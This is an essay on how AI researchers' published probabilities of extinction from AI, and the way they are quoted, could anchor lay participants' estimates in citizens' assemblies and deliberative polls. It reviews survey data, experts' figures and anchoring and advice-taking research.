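# How Experts' Probability Figures Influence Lay Estimates of AI Extinction Risk in Public Deliberation

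## The figures experts quote and the bodies that hear them

Estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction appear in surveys, interviews and news reports, and the highest are thousands of times the lowest. Citizens who meet to deliberate on AI policy are likely to hear some of them. Psychologists have found that people's estimates tend to shift towards a number they saw beforehand, an effect called anchoring. The choice of expert to quote may therefore influence how dangerous these citizens think AI is, and perhaps what they recommend to their governments.

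Suppose that two groups of a hundred residents, drawn by lot from the same city, each spend a weekend on whether their government should press for slower AI development. They hear the same speakers and read booklets that are identical except for one sentence. The first group reads that experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at "about 0.4%", and the second reads that experts put it at "10 to 20%", which is 25 to 50 times higher. An organiser could defend either sentence, since both figures lie well inside the range that experts have published. If the second group goes home more worried, that sentence is probably the reason. This may not be a problem, because people who know little about a subject ought to learn something from those who know more.

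A *credence* is the probability a person assigns to a claim; someone with a 5% credence in rain tomorrow would consider odds of 19 to 1 against it fair. An *extinction probability* is a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction. Published figures often include permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose control of their future, and many give no time frame.

A *citizens' assembly* is a body of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, discuss it and write recommendations. According to DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes the method, the OECD had counted almost 600 by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion. A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and small-group discussion, often with a control group that gets neither. A deliberative poll that asked about extinction would show any shift in the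 participants' probabilities, whereas an assembly's members could revise their estimates and publish recommendations without mentioning them.

Numbers can enter either kind of event at several points. The briefing document may contain them, and everybody reads it, usually before anything else. An expert may offer a personal figure in a talk, or a participant may ask for one in the question session, where the organisers have little control over the answer. A survey question can mention an expert's estimate, and its answer ranges are numbers too. Participants also bring figures from the news or look them up during the break. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put a question from a well-known survey of AI researchers to 241 language models from 33 developers. He cautions that the answers are not independent judgements and probably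 reflect training data, including published expert polls. A participant who checks a speaker's number with a chatbot may therefore get a figure based on the same poll and count it as a second opinion.

### What AI researchers answer in surveys

The poll comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, which has run it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, which drew responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues, about 15% of those contacted. Each respondent to the extinction question saw one of three wordings, all about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

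| Wording of the question | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it (no deadline) | 5% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes it (no deadline) | 10% | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. In the second row, the median for extinction through loss of control is twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so cannot be more probable. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts assigned the versions at random and the same gap had appeared the year before, so the wording is the most likely cause. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier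 to picture.

Adding a 100-year deadline, however, did not change the median and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points. Either the researchers place nearly all of the risk within the next hundred years, or they largely ignored the deadline.

An organiser using only this survey could truthfully write 5%, 10%, 14%, 16% or 19% in a briefing. The organiser could also truthfully write that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Grace and colleagues treat this sensitivity to framing as a reason to doubt that the answer to any single question is an accurate guide. They add that their respondents are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting.

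AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes it in detail. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%; after they removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. On the wording without a deadline, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three wordings, with 1,489 answers, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, from the Czech site SMARTmania, gives the same median and a mean of 18%.

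The median estimate of extinction risk rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about two points, so a headline saying that researchers' estimate had doubled would be accurate but misleading. Researchers tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023 the share who answered 10% or more was already between 41% and 51% across the three wordings of the extinction question. Once that share passes half, the median is at least 10%, so a modest shift in the answers can double it. Portfolio also reports two cautions from the survey's organisers. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample, and the answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

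All of these figures include disempowerment as well as extinction. A respondent who answered 10% may have meant 9% for a world in which people survive but are disempowered and 1% for one in which no one survives. Each answer is therefore an upper limit on that respondent's probability of extinction, and the survey does not measure how much lower that probability is.

### Individual experts, and what their numbers refer to

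Most people hear these numbers from individual experts rather than from survey reports. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works there on aligning AI systems with human values, wrote in support that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The body of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports the estimate this way, but the summary at the top of the page gives the deadline as "this decade" and attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". Anyone who read only the summary would think that several researchers had given the estimate and that it covered a period ending about six years sooner.

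On 9 September Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC programme Newsnight asked Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on machine learning, if he would put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years above 10%. NDTV Profit's *10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable* (2026) reproduces Newsnight's post about the exchange. Hinton answered that a 10% chance seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be very foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. The fuller transcript in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* also includes his remark that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Derbyshire supplied both the number and the deadline, and Hinton assented to them. A briefing writer could easily lose this detail by shortening the exchange to "Hinton: 10% within a decade".

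Hinton's own range has been 10% to 20%, but it has referred to more than one event. In an earlier interview that Fortune reported, he gave it as the chance that AI systems "will take over" and called it a "wild guess". In October 2026 it was the chance of human extinction over the coming decades, according to 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his interview with the Guardian. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had complained that the number rested on neither science nor research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything, but wanted to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He said nobody would get into a car that had a 10% chance of overturning. If he meant it that way, the figure is a warning, and an assembly that lists it in a table beside survey medians misreads it as a prediction.

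The time span attached to a figure matters as much as the outcome it describes. Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with current and former staff of the large AI laboratories. SMARTmania reports that in these interviews Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave a figure of at least 10%, which he himself finds absurdly high. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Irving attached no time span to his figure.

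Set beside Hubinger's 10%, Irving's 50% looks like a fivefold disagreement. It need not be one. If the risk were the same in every decade, a 10% chance per decade would leave a 0.9 chance of surviving each one, and over the 7.4 decades from 2026 to 2100 the chance of extinction would come to

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54,

or 54%. The assumption of a constant risk is crude (many people who worry about AI expect the danger to be concentrated in a short period), and nothing suggests that either man reasoned in this way. Still, two people with the same view of the future could give answers of 10% and 50% merely because one had a decade in mind and the other had no date at all.

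Conditions attached to a figure have a similar effect. *Will AI kill us all* also lists Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. A listener who thinks there is a 50% chance of such measures, and that they would remove the danger entirely, should infer a risk of 35%. If a speaker leaves out the condition, the listener infers 70%. The omission would be especially unfortunate in an assembly, because it would be meeting to discuss regulation and slowdowns.

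Comparing experts' figures over the same period does not always bring them closer. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and practised forecasters tried to persuade one another and mostly failed. The tournament's figure for extinction from AI this century was near 3%, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Hubinger's figure is more than three times as high and covers only a decade, so the disagreement is larger than the percentages alone suggest.

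The most extreme figures are too far apart for differences in definition to explain. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists probabilities of "doom" ranging from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and above 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI danger, to below 0.01% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. The list should not go into a briefing as it stands, because it is second-hand, with Wikipedia and the campaign group PauseAI among its sources, and because "doom", according to the paper, may mean extinction, disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe. Even so, Yampolskiy and LeCun evidently disagree about what AI will do, since no choice of outcome or date could plausibly reconcile their figures.

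Some experts avoid numbers. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he thinks the most likely outcome is that literally everyone dies (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano speaks of "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). An assembly might get no figure from Christiano in person but would find him listed at 46% if it consulted *The AI Risk Spectrum*.

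Other percentages in circulation sound like extinction probabilities but are not. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars in losses. A million deaths would leave more than 99.9% of humanity alive. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had also run the persuasion tournament, asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to the Greek site Insider.gr, in *Bloomberg*. That 10% is a share of people, not a probability, and a tired participant listening to a spoken presentation could well confuse the two.

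### A proposed assembly on the pace of AI

The two groups in the opening example are invented, but a real body of this kind is now under discussion. On 23 September 2026, Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, called for a citizens' assembly on how fast the most advanced AI should develop (*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore 2026). Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* sets out a broader plan for public involvement.

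Landemore and Tang start from the fact that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had just agreed that the pace was a problem, yet their agreement did not stop the race. Each laboratory fears its rivals, and the American and Chinese governments fear each other. Landemore and Tang liken both races to the stag hunt in game theory, where every hunter would rather share a stag than eat a hare alone, but will chase the hare if they stop trusting the others to hold their places. The hunters need assurance rather than force, and on this account assurance takes verification and a witness whom all sides believe. Independent evaluators inside the laboratories could supply some of the verification, but evaluators who are hired by the laboratories and judge by thresholds the laboratories wrote will hardly reassure a competitor or a foreign government. Landemore and Tang therefore want an assembly that represents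 the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

Such an assembly would almost certainly have to ask how likely the worst outcome is, because the case for accepting the drawbacks of a slowdown depends on it. The choice of figures could also affect the assembly's independence. Hubinger, Nanda and Williams all work for companies whose pace it would be judging. The assembly would have reason to hear them for their inside knowledge, but also to ask whose other estimates it will be shown, given who employs them.

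Assembly members would also arrive with their own estimates, which can be far from the experts'. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a public event at Harvard University, using a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range and the mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, unlike an assembly drawn by lot, and the paper gives other likely reasons for the gap, including a change to the wording and the use of ranges instead of free answers. Hearing "experts say 10%" would have reassured most of that audience but alarmed someone who arrived with an estimate of 1%.

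## How a number seen first shifts a later estimate

Research on anchoring predicts that one of these listeners would lower their estimate towards 10%, the *anchor*, and the other would raise theirs. Some movement is sensible when the number comes from an expert. Psychologists became interested in the effect because people also move towards numbers that are irrelevant to the question.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described three rules of thumb that people use to judge uncertain things. One was to start from an available number and adjust it. Their best-known demonstration used a wheel of fortune, which they had secretly rigged, according to a student paper, *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*. The psychologist Scott Plous describes the procedure in a textbook chapter, *Anchoring and Adjustment*:

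1. The experimenter spins the wheel in front of a participant. It seems to stop at random, but it always stops at 10 or at 65.
2. The experimenter asks whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries is higher or lower than the number on the wheel.
3. The experimenter asks for the exact percentage.
4. After testing everyone, the researchers compare the answers of the people who saw 10 with those of the people who saw 65.

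The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among people who saw it stop at 65. Chance decided who saw which number, so the two groups should have had similar knowledge of the United Nations, and the number itself gave no information about the correct answer. The effect remained when Tversky and Kahneman offered money for accurate answers.

The *anchoring index* expresses the size of the effect as a single number. It is the difference between the two groups' medians, divided by the difference between the two anchors:

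anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20 / 55 ≈ 0.36.

The index is 0 if the anchors made no difference and 1 if the medians were as far apart as the anchors. On the wheel question, every ten points between the anchors produced a difference of about 3.6 points between the median answers.

The index comes from *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, by Jacowitz and Kahneman. To choose the anchors, they first put their questions to a calibration group that saw none, then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers as the low and high anchors for everyone else. This keeps the anchors within the range of answers ordinary people would give unprompted, and lets researchers compare questions about quantities as different as river lengths and percentages.

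If an index of 0.36 applied to the two groups of residents in the opening example, who read "0.4%" and "10 to 20%", their medians would differ by about five percentage points (taking 15% as the higher anchor). That gap is as large as the median AI researcher's estimate in 2023. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the wheel's index applies to estimates of extinction risk. The index can also understate an anchor's effect when probabilities are small. If anchors of 0.01% and 10% produced medians of 1% and 3%, the index would be only 0.2, although one group's median would be three times the other's.

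An experiment by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987), which Plous's chapter also covers, more closely resembles reading a briefing than the wheel-of-fortune experiment does, with its odd prompt and its question about United Nations membership, on which few people have views. Estate agents in Tucson, Arizona, spent twenty minutes touring a house that an appraiser had valued at $135,000. Each received a ten-page packet with the usual details of the house and others nearby, identical except for the asking price. Agents who read $119,900 put the house's appraised value at $114,204 on average, and agents who read $149,900 put it at $128,754. Dividing the gap in answers by the gap in prices, as the index does but with means instead of medians, gives just under 0.5.

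Most of that rise came between the lowest price and the next one up, so the agents were not simply following the number. An asking price is also some evidence of what a house is worth, so an agent may reasonably consider it. But when Northcraft and Neale asked the agents for the three main considerations behind their estimates, only one in ten mentioned the asking price. Some of the rest may have been embarrassed to admit using it. If the others were sincere, then one number in ten pages influenced professionals without their noticing, and asking assembly members what shaped their estimates would not be a reliable way to find out.

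### Anchors and the probability of nuclear war

The closest precedent for anchoring on AI extinction is Plous's research on nuclear war, from the last decade of the Cold War. Plous was dissatisfied with earlier studies that asked about soap operas and chemistry professors, because participants had little reason to care about the answers. He wanted to know whether an anchor could also shift beliefs about something people had thought about and feared. Between January 1985 and May 1987, he gave several versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people.

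He compared three conditions. In the low-anchor condition, the survey first asked whether an American–Soviet nuclear war was more or less than 1% likely. In the high-anchor condition, the figure was 90%, or 99% in one version. Both groups then gave their best estimate of the exact percentage chance. The third group gave an estimate without seeing any figure first.

In every version, people who had seen 1% gave lower estimates than people who had seen no figure, and people who had seen 90% or 99% gave higher ones. It made no significant difference whether Plous asked for the chance that a war would happen or the chance that it would not. The effect also did not seem to depend on how familiar respondents were with nuclear issues or how worried they were about them.

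Comparison with the group that saw no anchor shows that the 1% shifted people's estimates as well. Without that group, the whole gap between the other two might have come from the 90%, which could have frightened people into higher estimates. An organiser who quotes a low figure because it seems cautious is therefore still influencing participants' estimates.

Interviewers like to ask questions of the same form as the first one in Plous's survey. Victoria Derbyshire put one to Geoffrey Hinton on Newsnight, and viewers at home could make the same comparison with 10%. A moderator who opens a discussion by asking "Is it more or less than 10%?" would be repeating the first half of Plous's experiment with everyone in the room.

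Plous drew two practical lessons, one about survey questions that include numbers for some other purpose and one about advocates. A 1984 national poll asked Americans whether they would support a missile defence that could shoot down 90% of Soviet nuclear missiles, and he suspected that the question itself raised people's later estimates of how well such a defence would work. In 1986 a guest columnist in the New York Times argued against missile defence because even a system that stopped 99% of the Soviet arsenal might not be good enough. In arguing against the system, he gave readers the idea that it would be 99% effective.

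People who want AI development to slow down often argue that even a small chance of extinction, such as 1%, would be unacceptable. The argument may be a good one, but if anchoring works as it did in Plous's surveys, members of an assembly who accept it could estimate the risk as lower than they otherwise would.

Nuclear war in the 1980s and AI extinction today have much in common as things to estimate. Neither had happened before, so nobody could look up how often it happens. There are also several reasons not to carry the result over directly. Plous's anchors were 89 or 98 percentage points apart, far more than the figures that an assembly is likely to compare. His respondents made an explicit comparison just before they gave their estimates, and they did not discuss the question with anyone. His survey did not attribute the anchors to experts. And Plous's chapter gives the direction of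 the differences without the groups' averages, so it supports the claim that anchors move beliefs about catastrophe, but not a prediction of how far. (An index as large as the wheel's would have put the 1% and 90% groups about 32 points apart.)

### How reliable the effect is

Anchoring in its standard form has held up when other researchers repeated the experiments, while many other well-known results in psychology have shrunk or vanished. The largest review, a meta-analysis by Schley and Weingarten titled *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combines 2,601 measurements, 1,280 of them from comparisons between a high and a low anchor. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.765 to 0.884. If the answers follow bell curves of equal width, a random person from the high-anchor group will give a higher answer than a random person from the low-anchor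 group about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

Journals prefer to publish positive results, which makes averages of this kind too high. Schley and Weingarten found extensive bias of this sort, but the effect remained large after they corrected for it. *The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) collects individual answers from 96 studies, including unpublished ones, for a total of 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people. Anchoring effects did not differ between published and unpublished studies, or between studies with plans registered in advance and studies without them. Selective publication is therefore unlikely to have created the effect.

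In the meta-analysis, some kinds of anchoring had much weaker effects than the average of 0.825 and others much stronger. About 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept for things, found only a moderate effect, smaller than the early experiments had suggested. The average would therefore be a poor forecast for any particular briefing, and the size of the effect there would have to be tested directly.

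The clearest dividing line runs between numbers that people compare with the thing they are estimating and numbers that they merely see. Plous's respondents made such a comparison. In a bolder line of research, which began with a 2008 paper by Critcher and Gilovich, psychologists claimed that a number in the background was enough, even one with no connection to the question. A later repeat of one of that paper's studies, with a much larger sample, found no effect. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* judges the whole line of research to be unsound, and notes that a meta-analysis and new experiments by David Shanks and colleagues (2020) led to the same conclusion. Schley and Weingarten also report reduced or absent effects for numbers merely seen. (The usual name for a number of this kind is an *incidental anchor*. The number on the wheel of fortune was not one, because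 participants had to compare it with the quantity they were estimating.)

An assembly's organisers therefore need not worry about the page numbers in the booklet, the price of lunch or the number on a participant's name badge, which are unlikely to change anyone's estimate of extinction risk. An expert's figure in the booklet is more likely to do so, even if nobody asks readers to compare it with anything, because it concerns the same quantity that they will later estimate.

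One experiment shows that people can respond strongly to such a figure without a comparison question. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to estimate the lengths of rivers. They gave a hint that the true length was below or above a certain number, instead of asking a "more or less than" question. The number was about double the true length for some rivers and half of it for others. Estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres longer for the rivers with high numbers, although the two sets of rivers were about equally long. The hints were true, so it was reasonable for people to use them, as it is reasonable to use an expert's estimate. The shift is therefore some mixture of learning and anchoring, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed.

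Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, examined more than 50,000 estimates for signs that some people are consistently more swayed by anchors than others. People influenced by an anchor on one question were not reliably influenced by one on the next. Organisers currently have no test to identify the participants most likely to follow a quoted figure.

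### Why estimates move, and what follows for tiny probabilities

Psychologists agree far more about the effect than about its cause. The rival explanations matter here because they differ on what happens with very small probabilities, and on whether a person whose estimate has shifted has also changed their mind. We can compare them using a hypothetical participant who knows little about AI and would find any extinction probability from 0.1% to 20% believable.

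Tversky and Kahneman attributed the effect to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, notice that it is wrong, move away from it and stop too early. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described the process as a loop, which Röseler and colleagues set out in detail. A person tests whether the anchor is plausible. If it is not, the person moves a step away and tests again, stopping at the first plausible value. Because a range of values is plausible, the person stops at the edge of that range nearest the anchor. The imaginary participant would come down from 90% and stop at 20%, or come up from 0.001% and stop at 0.1%.

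On this account, once a quoted figure lies outside the range a participant finds plausible, making it more extreme changes nothing, so 0.00001% would leave the participant at 0.1% just as 0.001% did. If the figure is inside the range, the participant has no reason to move away from it and adopts it whole. The most influential figures are therefore the believable ones, and a wider range leaves more room for influence. Ranges for AI extinction must be very wide if experts' own estimates run from below 0.01% to 99.9%.

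Some of the best evidence for adjustment comes from a task in which nobody supplies an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked two groups of students to estimate a product quickly. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median estimate of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had apparently multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward from there, but not far enough.

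The loop also implies that people with less time should stay closer to the anchor, because they get through fewer steps. Röseler and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people and found no such effect in any of them. In the river study, people with a time limit took about half as long as the others and were no more influenced by the numbers. The team concluded that researchers should discard the present version of the model, though they still expect some form of adjustment to explain anchoring. Their conclusion seems a little too firm. People with the time limit in the river study did not report feeling more hurried than the others, so half the usual time may have been enough. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 participants, found that anchors had more influence on people whose minds were occupied with another task,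 as one would expect if adjusting takes effort.

Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, selective recall. When people consider whether the true value might equal the anchor, they search their memories for evidence that it does, and that evidence is still fresh when they give their own estimate. The imaginary participant would think of past technologies that turned out well, and of being able to switch a computer off, if asked whether the risk is more or less than 0.01%. If asked about 50%, they would think of films and of warnings from scientists. Since 0.01% and 0.1% would bring much the same reassuring thoughts to mind, the two anchors should have about the same effect.

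The evidence for this explanation has not held up. Harris and colleagues (2019) failed to replicate findings that supported the theory, Bahník reported further contrary results in 2021, and Röseler and colleagues regard it as falsified. The results of *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* also fit it less well than they fit adjustment. If the theory were right, deliberation would suffer, because participants who had read a low figure would bring reassuring reasons to the discussion, and those arguments would spread the figure's influence to people who had never seen it. A quoted figure could still start people thinking along certain lines, as any statement might, but the theory no longer gives much reason to expect this.

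Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon suggested that an anchor may change how people use the response scale without changing their beliefs. A probability of 1% may seem small next to 20% but large next to 0.001%. If the imaginary participant thinks of the risk as "small but real", this person might write 3% after seeing 20% and 0.05% after seeing 0.001%, a sixtyfold difference between two reports of the same opinion. Estimates of tiny probabilities are especially susceptible to this effect because most people have no feel for the difference between one in a thousand and one in a hundred thousand.

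On this view, when the average estimate jumps after a talk, people may have changed how they use the probability scale rather than how likely they think extinction is. An organiser could test this by asking the same people, before and after the talk, a question without numbers, such as whether they worry more about AI than about pandemics. If only their use of the scale has changed, their answers should stay the same.

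This cannot be the whole explanation of anchoring, because anchors sometimes change what people do as well as how they use a scale. According to Plous's chapter, Daniel Cervone and Philip Peake (1986) found that arbitrary anchors influenced people's estimates of how well they would solve problems, and that those estimates affected how long they persisted.

The most ordinary explanation is that people assume a number is there for a reason. In conversation, a person who asks "Is it more or less than 10%?" usually picks 10% because it is somewhere near the truth. Survey respondents may assume the same of a researcher. If so, the effect should grow the more relevant the number seems and disappear when people know it is random. The imaginary participant would give 0.01% a good deal of weight if it came from a respected scientist, but none if it came from spinning a wheel.

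People seem to treat numbers as hints about the answer, and also to be influenced by numbers that are plainly not hints. Schley and Weingarten found weaker effects for random numbers and for numbers in a different unit from the answer, and *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that anchors had less influence when they were less informative about the answer. Because the metastudy varied informativeness experimentally, it shows that informativeness affects an anchor's influence, which a comparison of past studies cannot show. But numbers from a wheel of fortune still moved people's estimates by twenty points, even though no one had a reason to think those numbers were informative.

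*Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) proposes another possible cause, a reluctance to make adjustments that seem extreme. The experimenters used the last digit of each participant's mobile phone number to vary how extreme a given adjustment would appear, so participants could see that the variation was random. If the reluctance applies to probabilities, a person who has just heard 10% may hesitate to answer 0.01%, because that would imply the speaker was wrong by a factor of a thousand. Someone who believed 10% may likewise hesitate to say so after hearing 0.01%.

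These explanations are compatible, and Röseler and colleagues note that no theory yet accounts for all anchoring effects. The explanations all imply that a number can influence people more when they know less about where the answer lies. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* tested a version of this idea in 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults, on subjects from hotel prices to the number of dots in a picture. Larger quantities are harder to judge precisely, so people find a wider range of answers plausible, and the anchors had more influence on estimates of larger quantities.

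### Knowledge, plausibility and precision

Evidence is mixed on whether knowledge protects people from anchoring, which matters because a citizens' assembly spends much of its time informing its members. The metastudy found that people who felt they knew more about a question were less influenced by the anchor. An earlier version of Schley and Weingarten's work, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also associates knowledge with a smaller effect, but the two are not independent, as the earlier version appears to include the same experiment. Plous found no sign that familiarity with nuclear issues helped, and the estate agents in Tucson were influenced even though they valued property for a living. *What have I just done?* reports that anchors shift even people's judgments about their own recent behaviour, which one would expect them to know well.

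These results are easier to reconcile if knowledge protects against anchoring only when it narrows the range of plausible answers. Someone who has read that the Mississippi is over 2,000 miles long will not be swayed by an anchor of 70 miles. But reading about nuclear strategy does not narrow the range of plausible probabilities for nuclear war, and neither does reading about machine learning for extinction from AI. An assembly's members could learn a great deal about AI over a weekend and remain as susceptible to an anchor as before.

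Firm political opinions may not protect people from anchoring. The student paper on depth of processing and delay describes research in which people proposed the best number of immigrants for a country to admit. The anchor influenced people of different political leanings alike.

Even implausible anchors shift estimates. George Quattrone and colleagues (1984) asked people whether the average price of a college textbook was above or below $7,128.53, and whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees. According to Plous's chapter, these numbers influenced later estimates as much as plausible ones did. Quattrone's team concluded that the effect grows as the anchor gets further from what people would have said unprompted, and then levels off. Strack and Mussweiler found that anchors of 1215 and 1992 influenced estimates of the year Einstein first visited the United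 States as much as 1905 and 1939 did, according to an online essay also called *Anchoring and Adjustment*. Other experimenters have found that extreme anchors have less effect than moderate ones, but the metastudy, which varied extremity directly and on a larger scale, found that more extreme anchors had larger effects.

Participants who laugh at a figure of 99.9% may therefore still give higher estimates after hearing it. However, nobody in the experiments with absurd numbers claimed that San Francisco was actually 558 degrees hot. An expert who tells an assembly that the risk is 99.9% means it, and listeners who find the claim ridiculous may ignore the expert altogether.

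In the metastudy, the precision of the anchor had little or no effect. Several theories imply that it should, with people's estimates staying closer to a figure of 0.38%, which sounds calculated, than to "about 0.4%", which sounds like a guess. An organiser therefore can't count on rounding experts' figures to reduce their influence, but may have other reasons to round them, such as being honest about how rough they are.

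The same experiment found that paying people for accuracy had little or no effect on anchoring. Comparisons of past studies in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* had suggested that payment reduces anchoring, but those studies also differed in other ways, so the direct test deserves more weight. Trying harder does not seem to overcome anchoring. *Anchoring effect*, a review chapter by the proponents of selective recall, makes the stronger claim that estimates typically move towards the anchor even when people deliberately work against it.

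The remaining difference between the laboratory and an assembly is the delay between the anchor and the estimate. In the standard experiment, people give their estimate within seconds of seeing the anchor, but an assembly participant may read a figure on Friday evening and fill in a questionnaire on Sunday afternoon. The metastudy found that a page break between the anchor and the estimate made little difference, so moving a figure to an earlier page of a survey would probably not remove its effect. The student paper tested longer delays and found no significant change in the effect, but one such result from a single student project is weak evidence that anchoring lasts. The delays in both experiments were also far shorter than a weekend, during which participants hear other speakers, argue with their neighbours and sleep.

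## Telling anchoring from learning from an expert

A participant who moves towards an expert's figure may be learning from the expert, or may be anchoring on the figure, as people in earlier experiments did with a number from a spun wheel. The shift looks the same on the questionnaire in both cases.

Collins, in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, treats anchoring as a rule of thumb that can backfire in some settings rather than a defect in itself. Someone bidding for a four-bedroom house could reasonably start from the price of the three-bedroom house next door and add something for the extra room, because the two prices are related. Whether a participant should move towards an expert's extinction probability likewise depends on whether that number is related to the truth, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether it is. Experiments would need to test whether participants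 take this relation into account or would have moved towards any number.

### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists mostly study advice with a task that Sniezek and Buckley introduced in 1995, which Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, describes. A participant estimates some quantity, sees another person's estimate of it, and may then revise the first answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the adviser's figure that the participant moves:

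weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

If someone estimates the distance between two cities at 400 kilometres, sees an adviser's estimate of 600 and changes theirs to 450, they have moved 50 kilometres out of a possible 200, a weight of 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it. This measure requires a first estimate from every participant, whereas the anchoring index compares two groups.

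The usual benchmark is 0.5. If two people are equally good at a task and their errors are independent, the errors partly cancel and the average of the two estimates tends to be closer to the truth than either one. A better adviser deserves more. If neither person tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

s² / (s² + a²),

where s is the typical size of the participant's own error and a that of the adviser's. An expert whose errors are half as large as the listener's should get a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The listener has to know who is better, of course, and by how much. Bednarik and Schultze, in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, compare averaging with other strategies and show that the best choice depends on how well people can detect such differences in ability.

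Most people give advice less weight than this. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, combined 346 results from 129 samples, with 17,296 participants in all. The average weight was 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.42. Studies with low weights seem to be missing from the literature, so the true average may be lower still. Psychologists have two main explanations. People know the reasons for their own estimate but not for the adviser's, and many people also think that they are better at the task than they are. (An older explanation was that people anchor on their own first estimate, but Treffenstädt reports that comparisons have favoured the other two.)

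If assembly members behave like the participants in the advice experiments, they may learn too little from a well-informed speaker. An organiser should worry about this as well as about anchoring, where members follow a number too readily.

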